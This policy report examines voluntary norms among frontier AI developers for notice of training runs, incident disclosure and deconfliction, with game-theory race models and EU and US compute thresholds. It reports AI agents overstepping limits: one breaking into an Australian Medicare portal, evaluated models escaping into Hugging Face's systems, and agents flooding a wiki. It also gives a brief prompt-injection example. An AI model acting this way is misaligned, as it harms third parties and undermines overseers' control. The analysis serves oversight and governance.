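# Voluntary Norms Among AI Developers for Training-Run Notification, Incident Disclosure and Deconfliction

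## The basic terms

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI had assigned to research public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read non-public files. The Australian government did not hear of it until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

In much of the world, voluntary norms govern how soon a company should report an incident, to whom, and in what detail. Voluntary norms are shared expectations of conduct that no law enforces, whether or not anyone has written them down. This report covers the norms for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. These norms concern notice of large training runs, disclosure of incidents, and deconfliction, which means ways for developers to avoid harming or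 alarming one another in the ordinary course of their work.

### Training runs and their size

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model. Frontier models go through two main kinds of run. In pre-training, the model works through trillions of fragments of text and code, predicting each next one, while an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right prediction more likely. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a figure on the web, a scorer marks each attempt, and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that scored well.

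During pre-training a model only reads and predicts, so it cannot affect anyone else's computers. Reinforcement learning often trains agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, and an agent can do damage long before its developer releases it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A "run" here is a single attempt at a task, but notification norms concern the whole training effort. The boundaries of that effort are less clear than the definition suggests. Pre-training has a fairly clear first day, but a developer may add reinforcement learning to the same model in stages, stop, and start again.

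Developers and regulators measure a run in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication. For pre-training a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments, or tokens, that the model processes. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model of 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

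This count of operations suits a norm of advance notice because a developer knows it, at least roughly, before the run begins, but can measure the finished model's capability only after the run. The count is also the same whether the developer uses many chips for a month or fewer chips for several months. It is a crude measure of danger, because better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and because the formula does not fit reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts. A comparatively small reinforcement learning run can add a hazardous skill to a model whose pre-training ended months earlier.

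### The main bodies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are the best-known American frontier developers; Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are among the leading Chinese ones. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body whose members share information about risks. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies are not members, so a norm among FMF members would not cover the whole industry.

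The US government's main point of contact is CAISI, a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models and writes guidance but does not regulate. In Europe the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and receives reports of serious incidents. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks unaided, can examine a developer's systems and check what the developer says about them, but only as far as the developer gives them access.

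CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and the centre now appears, in ExecutiveGov for instance, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the new term takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, and that researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people. In American documents of this period, an "SI incident" is an AI incident.

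### Notification, disclosure and deconfliction

Training-run notification means telling a government, another developer or the public that a large run is planned, under way, paused or finished, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The closest precedent is the confidence-building measure, which in Cold War diplomacy meant a step that lowered the risk of misjudging another party's actions. For example, states on both sides gave advance notice of large military manoeuvres so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion.

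Incident disclosure means telling affected parties, authorities, other developers or the public about something that has already happened. It covers both formal reports to an authority and the looser exchange of lessons among companies, though the Frontier Model Forum would keep the two separate. In its scheme, reports go from company to authority after a defined trigger, while sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. The Forum also distinguishes both from incident response, the work of containing the damage, and warns that an authority may be able to receive reports but have nobody able to act on them.

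Deconfliction is a military term for keeping friendly forces out of each other's way. Among AI developers, it covers arrangements that keep different organizations' activities from interfering with one another or being mistaken for attacks, such as a staffed contact point, a way to confirm that odd traffic comes from a test, and an agreement about which systems test agents must never touch. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under evaluation in July 2026 got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deconfliction is needed in such cases because an escaped test and a hostile intrusion can look much the same to the engineers whose systems are affected, but require different responses.

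All of this information can go to four kinds of recipient, whose needs differ.

- **The affected party**, whose systems or data the model reached, needs technical detail quickly in order to close the hole and look for other damage.
- **A government** can warn other possible victims and notice a pattern across companies, but may also investigate or punish the company that reports.
- **Other developers** can check whether their own models do the same thing. They are also competitors.
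- **The public**, including researchers and journalists, can judge whether a company's assurances deserve belief, though a report that appears before a repair may help attackers.

Notifying one of these recipients does not notify the others, and recipients of the same kind do not all want the same thing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said some countries want a thorough analysis first and others want to hear at once. Lehane was defending a company that had just conceded it was too slow, but any developer faces the choice between reporting early with little detail and waiting until it can report fully.

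Because a report can become evidence against its sender, some schemes offer a safe harbour, a promise that people who report under set conditions will avoid some or all legal penalties. In software security, for example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four allied authorities advised suppliers in July 2026 to assure researchers that good-faith work to find flaws is lawful under anti-hacking statutes, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Legal protection does little for someone who cannot find the right contact. The same article describes a researcher who found CISA's own access keys in a public code repository, sent nine emails without an answer, and reached the agency only by an indirect route that involved a reporter.

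### Incidents and near misses

In the broad sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Each written rule sets its own boundaries for these terms.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, proposed two categories of incident. The first covers attacks on an AI system, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. The second covers harm from the system's use or malfunction, such as help with a bioweapon or a failure in critical infrastructure. In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance with a narrower concept, the "SI control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this occurs when one or more agents take significant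 uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

Whether an event counts as a control incident depends largely on whether the agent's action was "uninstructed". Suppose an attacker hides a command in a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys it by copying out private files. Under the guidance, the agent was following an instruction, so this is not a control incident, although it fits the workshop's category of attacks on AI. If the agent copies the same files because they help it finish its assigned task, the event is a control incident.

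Definitions also differ on whether an incident must involve harm. OpenAI's agents once filled a dormant wiki with their posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that such an event doesn't fit cleanly into any of the reporting categories in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, since it involved neither a security breach nor measurable damage. It could qualify under the American definition if the posting was significant and crossed limits that OpenAI had set. One developer could therefore count an event that another leaves out, even though both are following a published text. Any comparison of how many incidents companies report has to allow for this difference.

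Near misses are more common and less embarrassing than incidents, and they can expose a weakness before it causes harm. The Frontier Model Forum holds that voluntary channels suit near misses better than formal reporting does, because a broad legal duty to report would make serious signals harder to spot and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The argument is plausible, but it also favours a lighter obligation for the companies that fund the Forum.

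### Degrees of voluntariness

"Voluntary" covers a range of arrangements, with habit at one end. In September 2026, OpenAI admitted that its disclosures of misbehaviour by its models had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to publish several together (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Outsiders can guess what a company will do from its habits, but they have no written commitment to cite when it does something else.

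In a unilateral pledge, one company sets its own commitments. OpenAI did this on 16 September when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs minor investigation, with no fixed time for complex cases. OpenAI's own investigators decide which category a case falls into, and the company can change the framework at any time. In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise, so each has rivals with an interest in pointing out its lapses. AI executives signed a joint pledge at the White House in September 2026 that covers internal evaluations, outside audits and oversight by company boards, according to TechRadar.

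FMF members signed an information-sharing contract in March 2025. Joining was voluntary, but the contract restricts what members may do with the information they receive. A company may use a rival's warning to improve its safeguards, for example, but not for purposes outside the agreed safety and security list. Official guidance issued in October by NIST, the NSA and CISA asks developers to notify affected parties, to share control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and, where appropriate, to tell the public "as early as feasible", in the wording of The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

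The scale does not include law. It ranks expectations by how far they have moved beyond a single company's control, which is only a weak guide to how firmly they bind, since a signed contract may constrain a firm more than an agency's advice. Voluntary norms and law also overlap. A company may choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but the AI Act's duties apply to it either way. In the United States, a lawyer's article in National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, through insurance questionnaires, contracts and lawsuits. No court had ruled on the point when the article was written.

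### Peacetime

Peacetime means a period with no armed conflict or acute crisis between the parties or their governments. The term is also used in diplomacy over cyberspace. United Nations members have endorsed voluntary norms for states, such as not attacking one another's critical infrastructure, and diplomats often call these peacetime norms because in war the law of armed conflict also applies. An AI incident does not by itself end peacetime. Companies can exchange reports about a misbehaving agent while relations between them and between their governments stay normal, and the norms among AI developers exist largely to keep those relations normal.

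Developers have good reasons to settle such norms early. Before an incident, no company knows whether it will be the one reporting or the one harmed, so each has an interest in terms that are fair to both. Afterwards, every clause helps or hurts a known party, and lawyers for the company at fault will advise it to say little. Contacts and trust also take time to build. The Frontier Model Forum argued in May 2026 that norms would be hard to revise once a major incident forced decisions under pressure.

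The events of the following months only partly support this. OpenAI's disclosure framework and the American guidance both appeared in the few months after the summer's incidents, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying in September that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards yet existed. Terms are easier to agree on in a calm period, but the companies did not have enough motive to write them before the incidents.

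### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help explain how such norms work and why developers keep or ignore them. Game theory can identify the conditions under which a self-interested company would tell its rivals the truth, but it cannot establish that real companies face those conditions. Written rules and proposals show what their drafters wanted and where the definitions leave gaps, but not whether developers comply. In exercises, officials and company staff act out a crisis. This quickly exposes problems such as a missing telephone number or an unclear chain of command, but the players know that their jobs and share prices are not at risk.

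Audits compare companies' promises with their conduct, but they rely on what outsiders can see. An auditor may mark a promise as broken when the company kept it in private, and will miss an incident that nobody disclosed. Legal analysis can explain why a company's lawyers might block a report that its engineers want to send, even where courts have not yet ruled on the question. The incidents of 2026 give the most direct evidence of how developers behave when candour could hurt them, but they are few and known only because somebody eventually spoke up. Aviation, nuclear power, arms control and other older fields have decades of experience with notice and reporting. How much of that experience applies to AI varies by case. For example, an airline cannot hide a crash, whereas an AI developer may be the only party that knows its agent misbehaved.

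## What game theory predicts about telling rivals

A developer may know something its rivals do not, such as that its next model will be far ahead of theirs, or that its agents have found a way out of a common type of test environment. Whether it gains by telling them depends on how they would respond. Game theorists study such questions by specifying the players, their choices, what each player knows and how much each values each outcome. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Most game-theoretic work on AI concerns races, in which a developer can move faster by taking less care.

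### Knowing a rival's capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later papers build on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

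A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range μ determines how much capability counts compared with corner-cutting. If μ is large, most gaps between teams are too wide to close by dropping precautions.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against that, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

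s = μ / (e × n)

with a ceiling of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises or as more teams join.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones. If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, again with a ceiling of 1. A leader with a rival close behind therefore drops most of its precautions. For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

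| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A frontier developer has a fair idea of what its own models can do, so the useful comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that also know their rivals'. At full enmity, sharing this knowledge never makes the race safer. At half enmity, sharing helps when μ, which measures how much capability counts, is below about 1.67, and hurts when μ is higher. This is because, without sharing, only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless winner appears only if all the teams happen to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. With sharing, a reckless winner can appear whenever two teams happen to be close in capability.

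The paper's formulas support a narrower claim than its abstract, which says without qualification that danger increases the more teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues accept in the text that sharing can be safer when enmity and μ are both low. They add that secrecy may obstruct the trust that teams would need to reach any agreement.

### How decisive the race is

In that model the higher score always wins. Research also involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it. Their players are two states developing a military technology, but the mathematics would serve for two companies. State i wins with probability

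exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

where k is capability minus safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1 and an 88% chance at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they now compete less if the gap is large but cut corners to get ahead if it is small. Which effect prevails depends on the following conditions.

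- When decisiveness and enmity are both high, and capability is spread widely enough, shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge.
- As decisiveness falls, shared knowledge becomes the safer of the two. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the order changes at m = 6.
- When decisiveness is close to zero, neither state takes risks, and knowledge makes no difference.

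The order changes because closely matched states that can see each other respond strongly to how much luck affects the outcome. Once cutting corners no longer makes a win nearly certain, both quickly restore their precautions. States that cannot see each other adjust more slowly, since a weak one still fears that its rival is stronger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles. The US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible Soviet figures might have prevented that build-up. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite gave the Americans solid evidence of a close rival, and they sped up. The paper uses one case for each combination of what rivals know and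 how large the gap between them is. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they show that the effects are possible but not how common they are.

It is hard to say how decisive the race among AI developers is. The paper associates high decisiveness with technologies that improve on an existing design in predictable steps, which describes much of frontier training. But a decisive race also needs a prize that one side wins, and several developers sell comparable models at the same time. Evidence on how laggards behave is mixed too. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), by contrast, human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players in an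 experiment have no shareholders or safety staff, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a company will become more cautious when it learns it is behind.

### Capability news and safety lessons

All of these results concern news of capability, meaning how good a rival's model is or how soon it will be ready. Training-run notification is mostly news of this kind, but an incident report can teach other developers what failed and how to prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that separates these two kinds of information. A developer has a capability frontier, the level it has reached, and a safety range, the highest level it can handle safely. It is in danger when its frontier passes its safety range. A developer that hears of a rival's progress is tempted to push its frontier outward, whereas one that learns from a failure extends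 its safety range.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues can be changed so that a shared lesson halves how much safety slows each team, making a team's score c − s/2. Dropping a given precaution then gains only half as much speed. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level doubles to 2μ/(e × n), still with a ceiling of 1. If only one team had the lesson, it would have a competitive advantage and therefore a reason not to share it.

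In the original model, a developer benefits from a rival's care only when the rival wins, and then only by 1 − e for each unit of safety, where e is the level of enmity. At full enmity it gains nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cases where the loser's failures also do harm. Both sides' precautions then contribute to the overall risk, so a developer has a stake in its rival's safety even if it expects to win. This fits AI developers better, because their agents can break into somebody's systems during training whether or not the company is leading. The extension also weakens each side's own effort, because part of the benefit of its care goes to the other. With full enmity, equal contributions and no knowledge of capability, equilibrium precautions are half what they would be if only the winner's mattered. Exchanging lessons can offset some of that loss, since lessons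 are easy to copy.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a compatible result in a model where two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop. A safety threshold advances at a steady rate, and if the more capable firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can keep pace with the threshold instead, and in between either outcome is possible. Faster progress on safety widens the conditions under which pacing is an equilibrium and narrows those for racing, but racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

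The same report often contains both kinds of information. A report that an agent escaped its test environment alerts others to the vulnerability, but also reveals that the agent was capable enough to find it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) raises a similar problem with governments sharing evaluation results before a model's release, since commercially valuable information might reach competitors. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. After an incident, a developer following this approach would tell all rivals which safeguard failed and what fixed it, but leave out scores and methods that would help them build a stronger model.

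A leading developer can also trade some of its capability for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. Each side complies because it would lose the other's contribution if it broke the pact. Competition law may restrict such an exchange between companies.

### Keeping a promise to tell

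A single exchange gives developers little reason to be honest, but most of them expect to deal with one another for years. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company may prefer that all take care while each gains by taking less care than the rest. The three, all at OpenAI at the time, list five factors that favour cooperation:

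- high trust between developers;
- a large shared gain if all cooperate;
- a small loss for a company that cooperates when others do not;
- a small gain for a company that exploits the others' cooperation;
- a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

The likely weak point of incident disclosure is that a company loses by cooperating alone. If it publishes its failures while its rivals stay silent, it may look like the most dangerous of the group just because it is the most open.

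A repeated game shows how these factors interact with delay. Two developers promise to tell each other about every large training run. In each period, each developer earns R = 3 if both comply and P = 1 once both have stopped complying. A developer that hides a run while the other complies earns T = 5. These payoffs are illustrative. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a developer values a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. Suppose cheating goes undetected for k periods, after which the other developer stops cooperating for good.

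Complying for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth [5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So δ must be at least 0.50 if the rival notices after one period, 0.79 after three and 0.94 after twelve. In each case the developer must value income at the time of discovery at least half as much as income today. A company that expects the race to end within a year, or fears running out of money before then, may value it less than that. A larger payoff from breaking the promise also makes it harder to keep. If T were 9, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the twelve-period case would need a δ of about 0.98.

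If a breach is discovered with probability q in each period, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q), which is 0.80 when q is 0.25. Parties other than the deceived rival can also impose the punishment. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers refuse to buy from a developer whose carelessness is discovered, so it earns nothing.

Permanent withdrawal is a poor sanction for late incident reports. A long delay, as in the Medicare case, can mean that a company concealed the incident or that it had not yet looked through its logs. If partners withdraw for good over an honest delay, everyone loses a source of safety lessons. A temporary suspension can deter breaches when detection is quick. With the same payoffs, a developer whose δ is at least 0.62 does not gain from a breach if its rival notices after one period and then suspends cooperation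 for two periods.

Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect of delay in their racing model, where a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys an AI model. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can keep to a safe pace only if this lag is shorter than a critical length. One of the paper's numerical examples uses a discount rate of 3, a safety threshold that moves at half the firms' top speed, and a constant disaster risk of 0.9 above the threshold. Pacing is then worth 0.40 in the paper's normalised units. Racing is worth 0.34 if the rival responds at once, but approaches 0.42 if the rival never finds out. The critical lag is about 0.6 units of the racing model's time. The numbers are artificial, but they show how secrecy alone can make racing the better choice for a firm. As a remedy, the paper suggests placing an evaluator such as METR inside each company to report on models before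 deployment.

Faster notice does not always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that can stop developing but cannot restart, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only if news travels much faster. Real developers can restart after a pause, so they would lose less by stopping first than the firms in this model do. Even so, the result suggests that companies planning a joint pause should agree on how to verify it before anyone is due to stop.

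### What silence reveals

The analysis so far has assumed that developers are bound by a promise. Disclosure theory predicts what a company will reveal without one. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, an audience takes silence as bad news, so almost everyone discloses.

Suppose every developer has a safety score, spread evenly between 0 and 100, which it can prove at no cost but cannot falsify. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing. The average among those still silent falls to 25, so developers above 25 publish too, and this continues until all but the very worst have published. Economists call this unravelling, and it would make a disclosure norm almost unnecessary.

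Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to disclose, because a company with a bad result then looks the same as one with no result. If there is an even chance that a developer has no score, developers scoring below 41 keep quiet, and customers rate a silent developer at 41. Even if 90% of developers have a score, those scoring below 24 keep quiet, and at 99% those scoring below 9 do.

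Incidents fit Dye's case well. When a developer reports nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether there was no break-in, the developer is concealing one, or it has yet to find one. The theory therefore supports measures that show outsiders that information exists. A developer that has given notice of a large training run can hardly claim later to have no test results from it. If developers regularly signed statements that no reportable incident had occurred, they would have to lie to conceal one, which carries more legal and reputational risk than silence.

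Unravelling also requires that disclosure do little harm to the developer making it. Workshop participants quoted in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that without a safe harbour, companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Audiences must also agree on what counts as good news for unravelling to occur. A very capable model impresses customers but may alarm rivals, so a developer might want to tell one and not the other.

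Full disclosure also doesn't always benefit those who disclose. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example with an attacker and a defender who may be strong or weak. A strong defender will prove its strength to deter the attacker, so the attacker can infer that a silent defender is weak. Defenders can be worse off on average than if no one could prove anything, and would do better to commit in advance to revealing nothing. This is a reason for developers to agree beforehand on which security details they will all withhold.

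### What the models leave out

The race models compare outcomes when rivals know something and when they do not. They do not explain why a developer would choose to tell rivals, a gap Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. Disclosure theory does explain that choice, but it assumes an audience of customers or investors who revise their opinion of a company, not rivals who might respond by training a larger model. A theory of telling rivals would need to explain both the decision to disclose and how rivals respond.

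Most of the models have two players, each acting as one person. In a real company, engineers and lawyers may disagree about what to report, and staff carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. There are also more than two frontier developers, and having more developers usually makes matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues find this in most of their cases, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed.

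Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. If so, developers have less reason to turn secretive at the last moment, but the temptation to hide a run never goes away. To make their analysis pessimistic, they also assume that companies seek only profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling.

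The largest omission in the race models is harm to outsiders. In these models a disaster strikes every player, so each has some selfish reason to prevent it. The Medicare break-in harmed an Australian public agency that was not competing with anyone. The models' payoffs do not include a developer's reasons for telling such a victim, whether law, reputation or conscience.

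## Written rules and proposals for giving notice of training runs

A developer willing to give notice of its training runs must decide which runs to report, when, to whom and in how much detail. It also needs terms for confidentiality, changes of plan and verification. The United States and the EU have worked out the most detailed answers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report large runs, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rules were final. The EU's AI Act contains a reporting duty that remains in force.

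A voluntary norm could borrow terms from any of these texts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme that developers could also adopt voluntarily. Its authors come from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind.

### Which runs count

The American order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly genetic sequences. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale, and places extra duties on its developer.

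Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

It passes 10²⁵ operations after 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days, and 10²⁶ after about 29 days. The following times are for smaller and larger clusters with the same chips and utilisation.

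| Chips | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 14 hours | 6 days |

A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, by the usual approximation for pre-training. No publicly known model had reached that level when Biden signed the order, so the American threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. The European threshold also covered some models that already existed.

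The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second at full speed, whatever they used it for. The cluster in the example is exactly at that threshold. Hardware is harder to hide than a training run, but people who know that a cluster exists still don't know when training starts.

Kolt and colleagues set no compute threshold. They propose that frontier developers report all current and upcoming training runs and, separately, any evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws or copy itself. A failed safety test would therefore trigger a report whatever the size of the run. Such a report comes later than one based on planned compute, because the developer must first have a model to test, but it is much more closely related to danger.

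### When to give notice

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. If the two weeks began only when the cluster in the example passed 10²⁵ operations, the developer could notify as late as day 17, when the run would have used almost 6 × 10²⁵. But a company that reserves 100,000 chips for a month knows the approximate total before it starts, and the Act's preamble makes this point about the planning of large runs. On that reading, the two weeks begin when the company commits to the run, and the Commission may hear of it before training starts.

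The American order covered "ongoing or planned" training. To implement this, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on any run above 10²⁶ that a company was conducting or planned to begin within six months. A six-month horizon would capture most large runs well in advance, but not those a company decides on at short notice. The cluster in the example could pass 10²⁶ and finish between two quarterly reports, so the government would learn of the run only afterwards.

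Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a report should be due a fixed number of days before or after deployment, or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. They also leave open whether governments should be notified at a different time from other developers. Deployment is a poor reference point for notices of training runs, because agents can cause damage during training and a company may use a model internally for months before it sells access.

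### Who receives what

The American order and the AI Act both require companies to notify a public authority, but not their rivals. Kolt and colleagues propose also informing other developers and outside experts, but would give each group different information.

| Information | Government | Participating developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and upcoming runs: model design, computing power, data, training methods | Yes | No | No |
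| Safety test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, security standards, internal review procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To protect trade secrets, this scheme would let rivals learn that a model had shown a dangerous skill, but not how large the model was or how its developer had trained it. This split between shared and withheld information also fits the race models, in which news of a close rival's capability can lead a developer to cut corners.

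Only developers that contribute would receive the shared information. This reciprocity gives a company a reason to join and stops others from collecting its safety lessons without contributing their own. But members would have no channel for warning an outside developer that was about to repeat a dangerous mistake.

Safety information is not always easy to distinguish from capability information. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced alignment technique, a method for making a model behave as its developer intends, may both make the model safer and improve the product. They give lists of examples instead of a definition. For cybersecurity, the government-only list includes the training datasets, the hardware, the software components of each run, and the cloud providers and data centres involved. For biology, it includes methods that improve particular biological skills and every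 life-sciences dataset in the training data.

The official texts require less detail, at least at first. The American order called for reports on training activities and the measures protecting them, possession of the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave. As Kolt and colleagues point out, it did not specify what the reports had to contain. The Commerce Department planned to send follow-up questions to each company that reported a run and give it 30 days to answer. Under the AI Act, the first notice need only show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may also argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

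Kolt and colleagues also list four things a government needs in order to use the information it receives: secure handling, technical competence, authority and resources to respond, and independence. They suggest sending cyber and biological information to specialised agencies instead of giving everything to one body. Their candidate recipients in the United States include the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025 and has technical staff but no power to stop a run.

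### Keeping the notice confidential

Notice of a coming training run could help a rival plan its own release or a thief decide when to try to steal the weights. The Biden administration based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which restricts publication of business information the government collects under it. The European Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk but must protect trade secrets in doing so.

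Kolt and colleagues propose that when companies exchange potentially damaging reports, the developer's name should be removed, though governments with adequate security could still see the name. They acknowledge that readers may sometimes guess the developer from the type of test. Anonymity would work even less well for notices of training runs, because only a handful of companies can put 100,000 chips on a single model, and rivals closely follow one another's data centres, suppliers and hiring.

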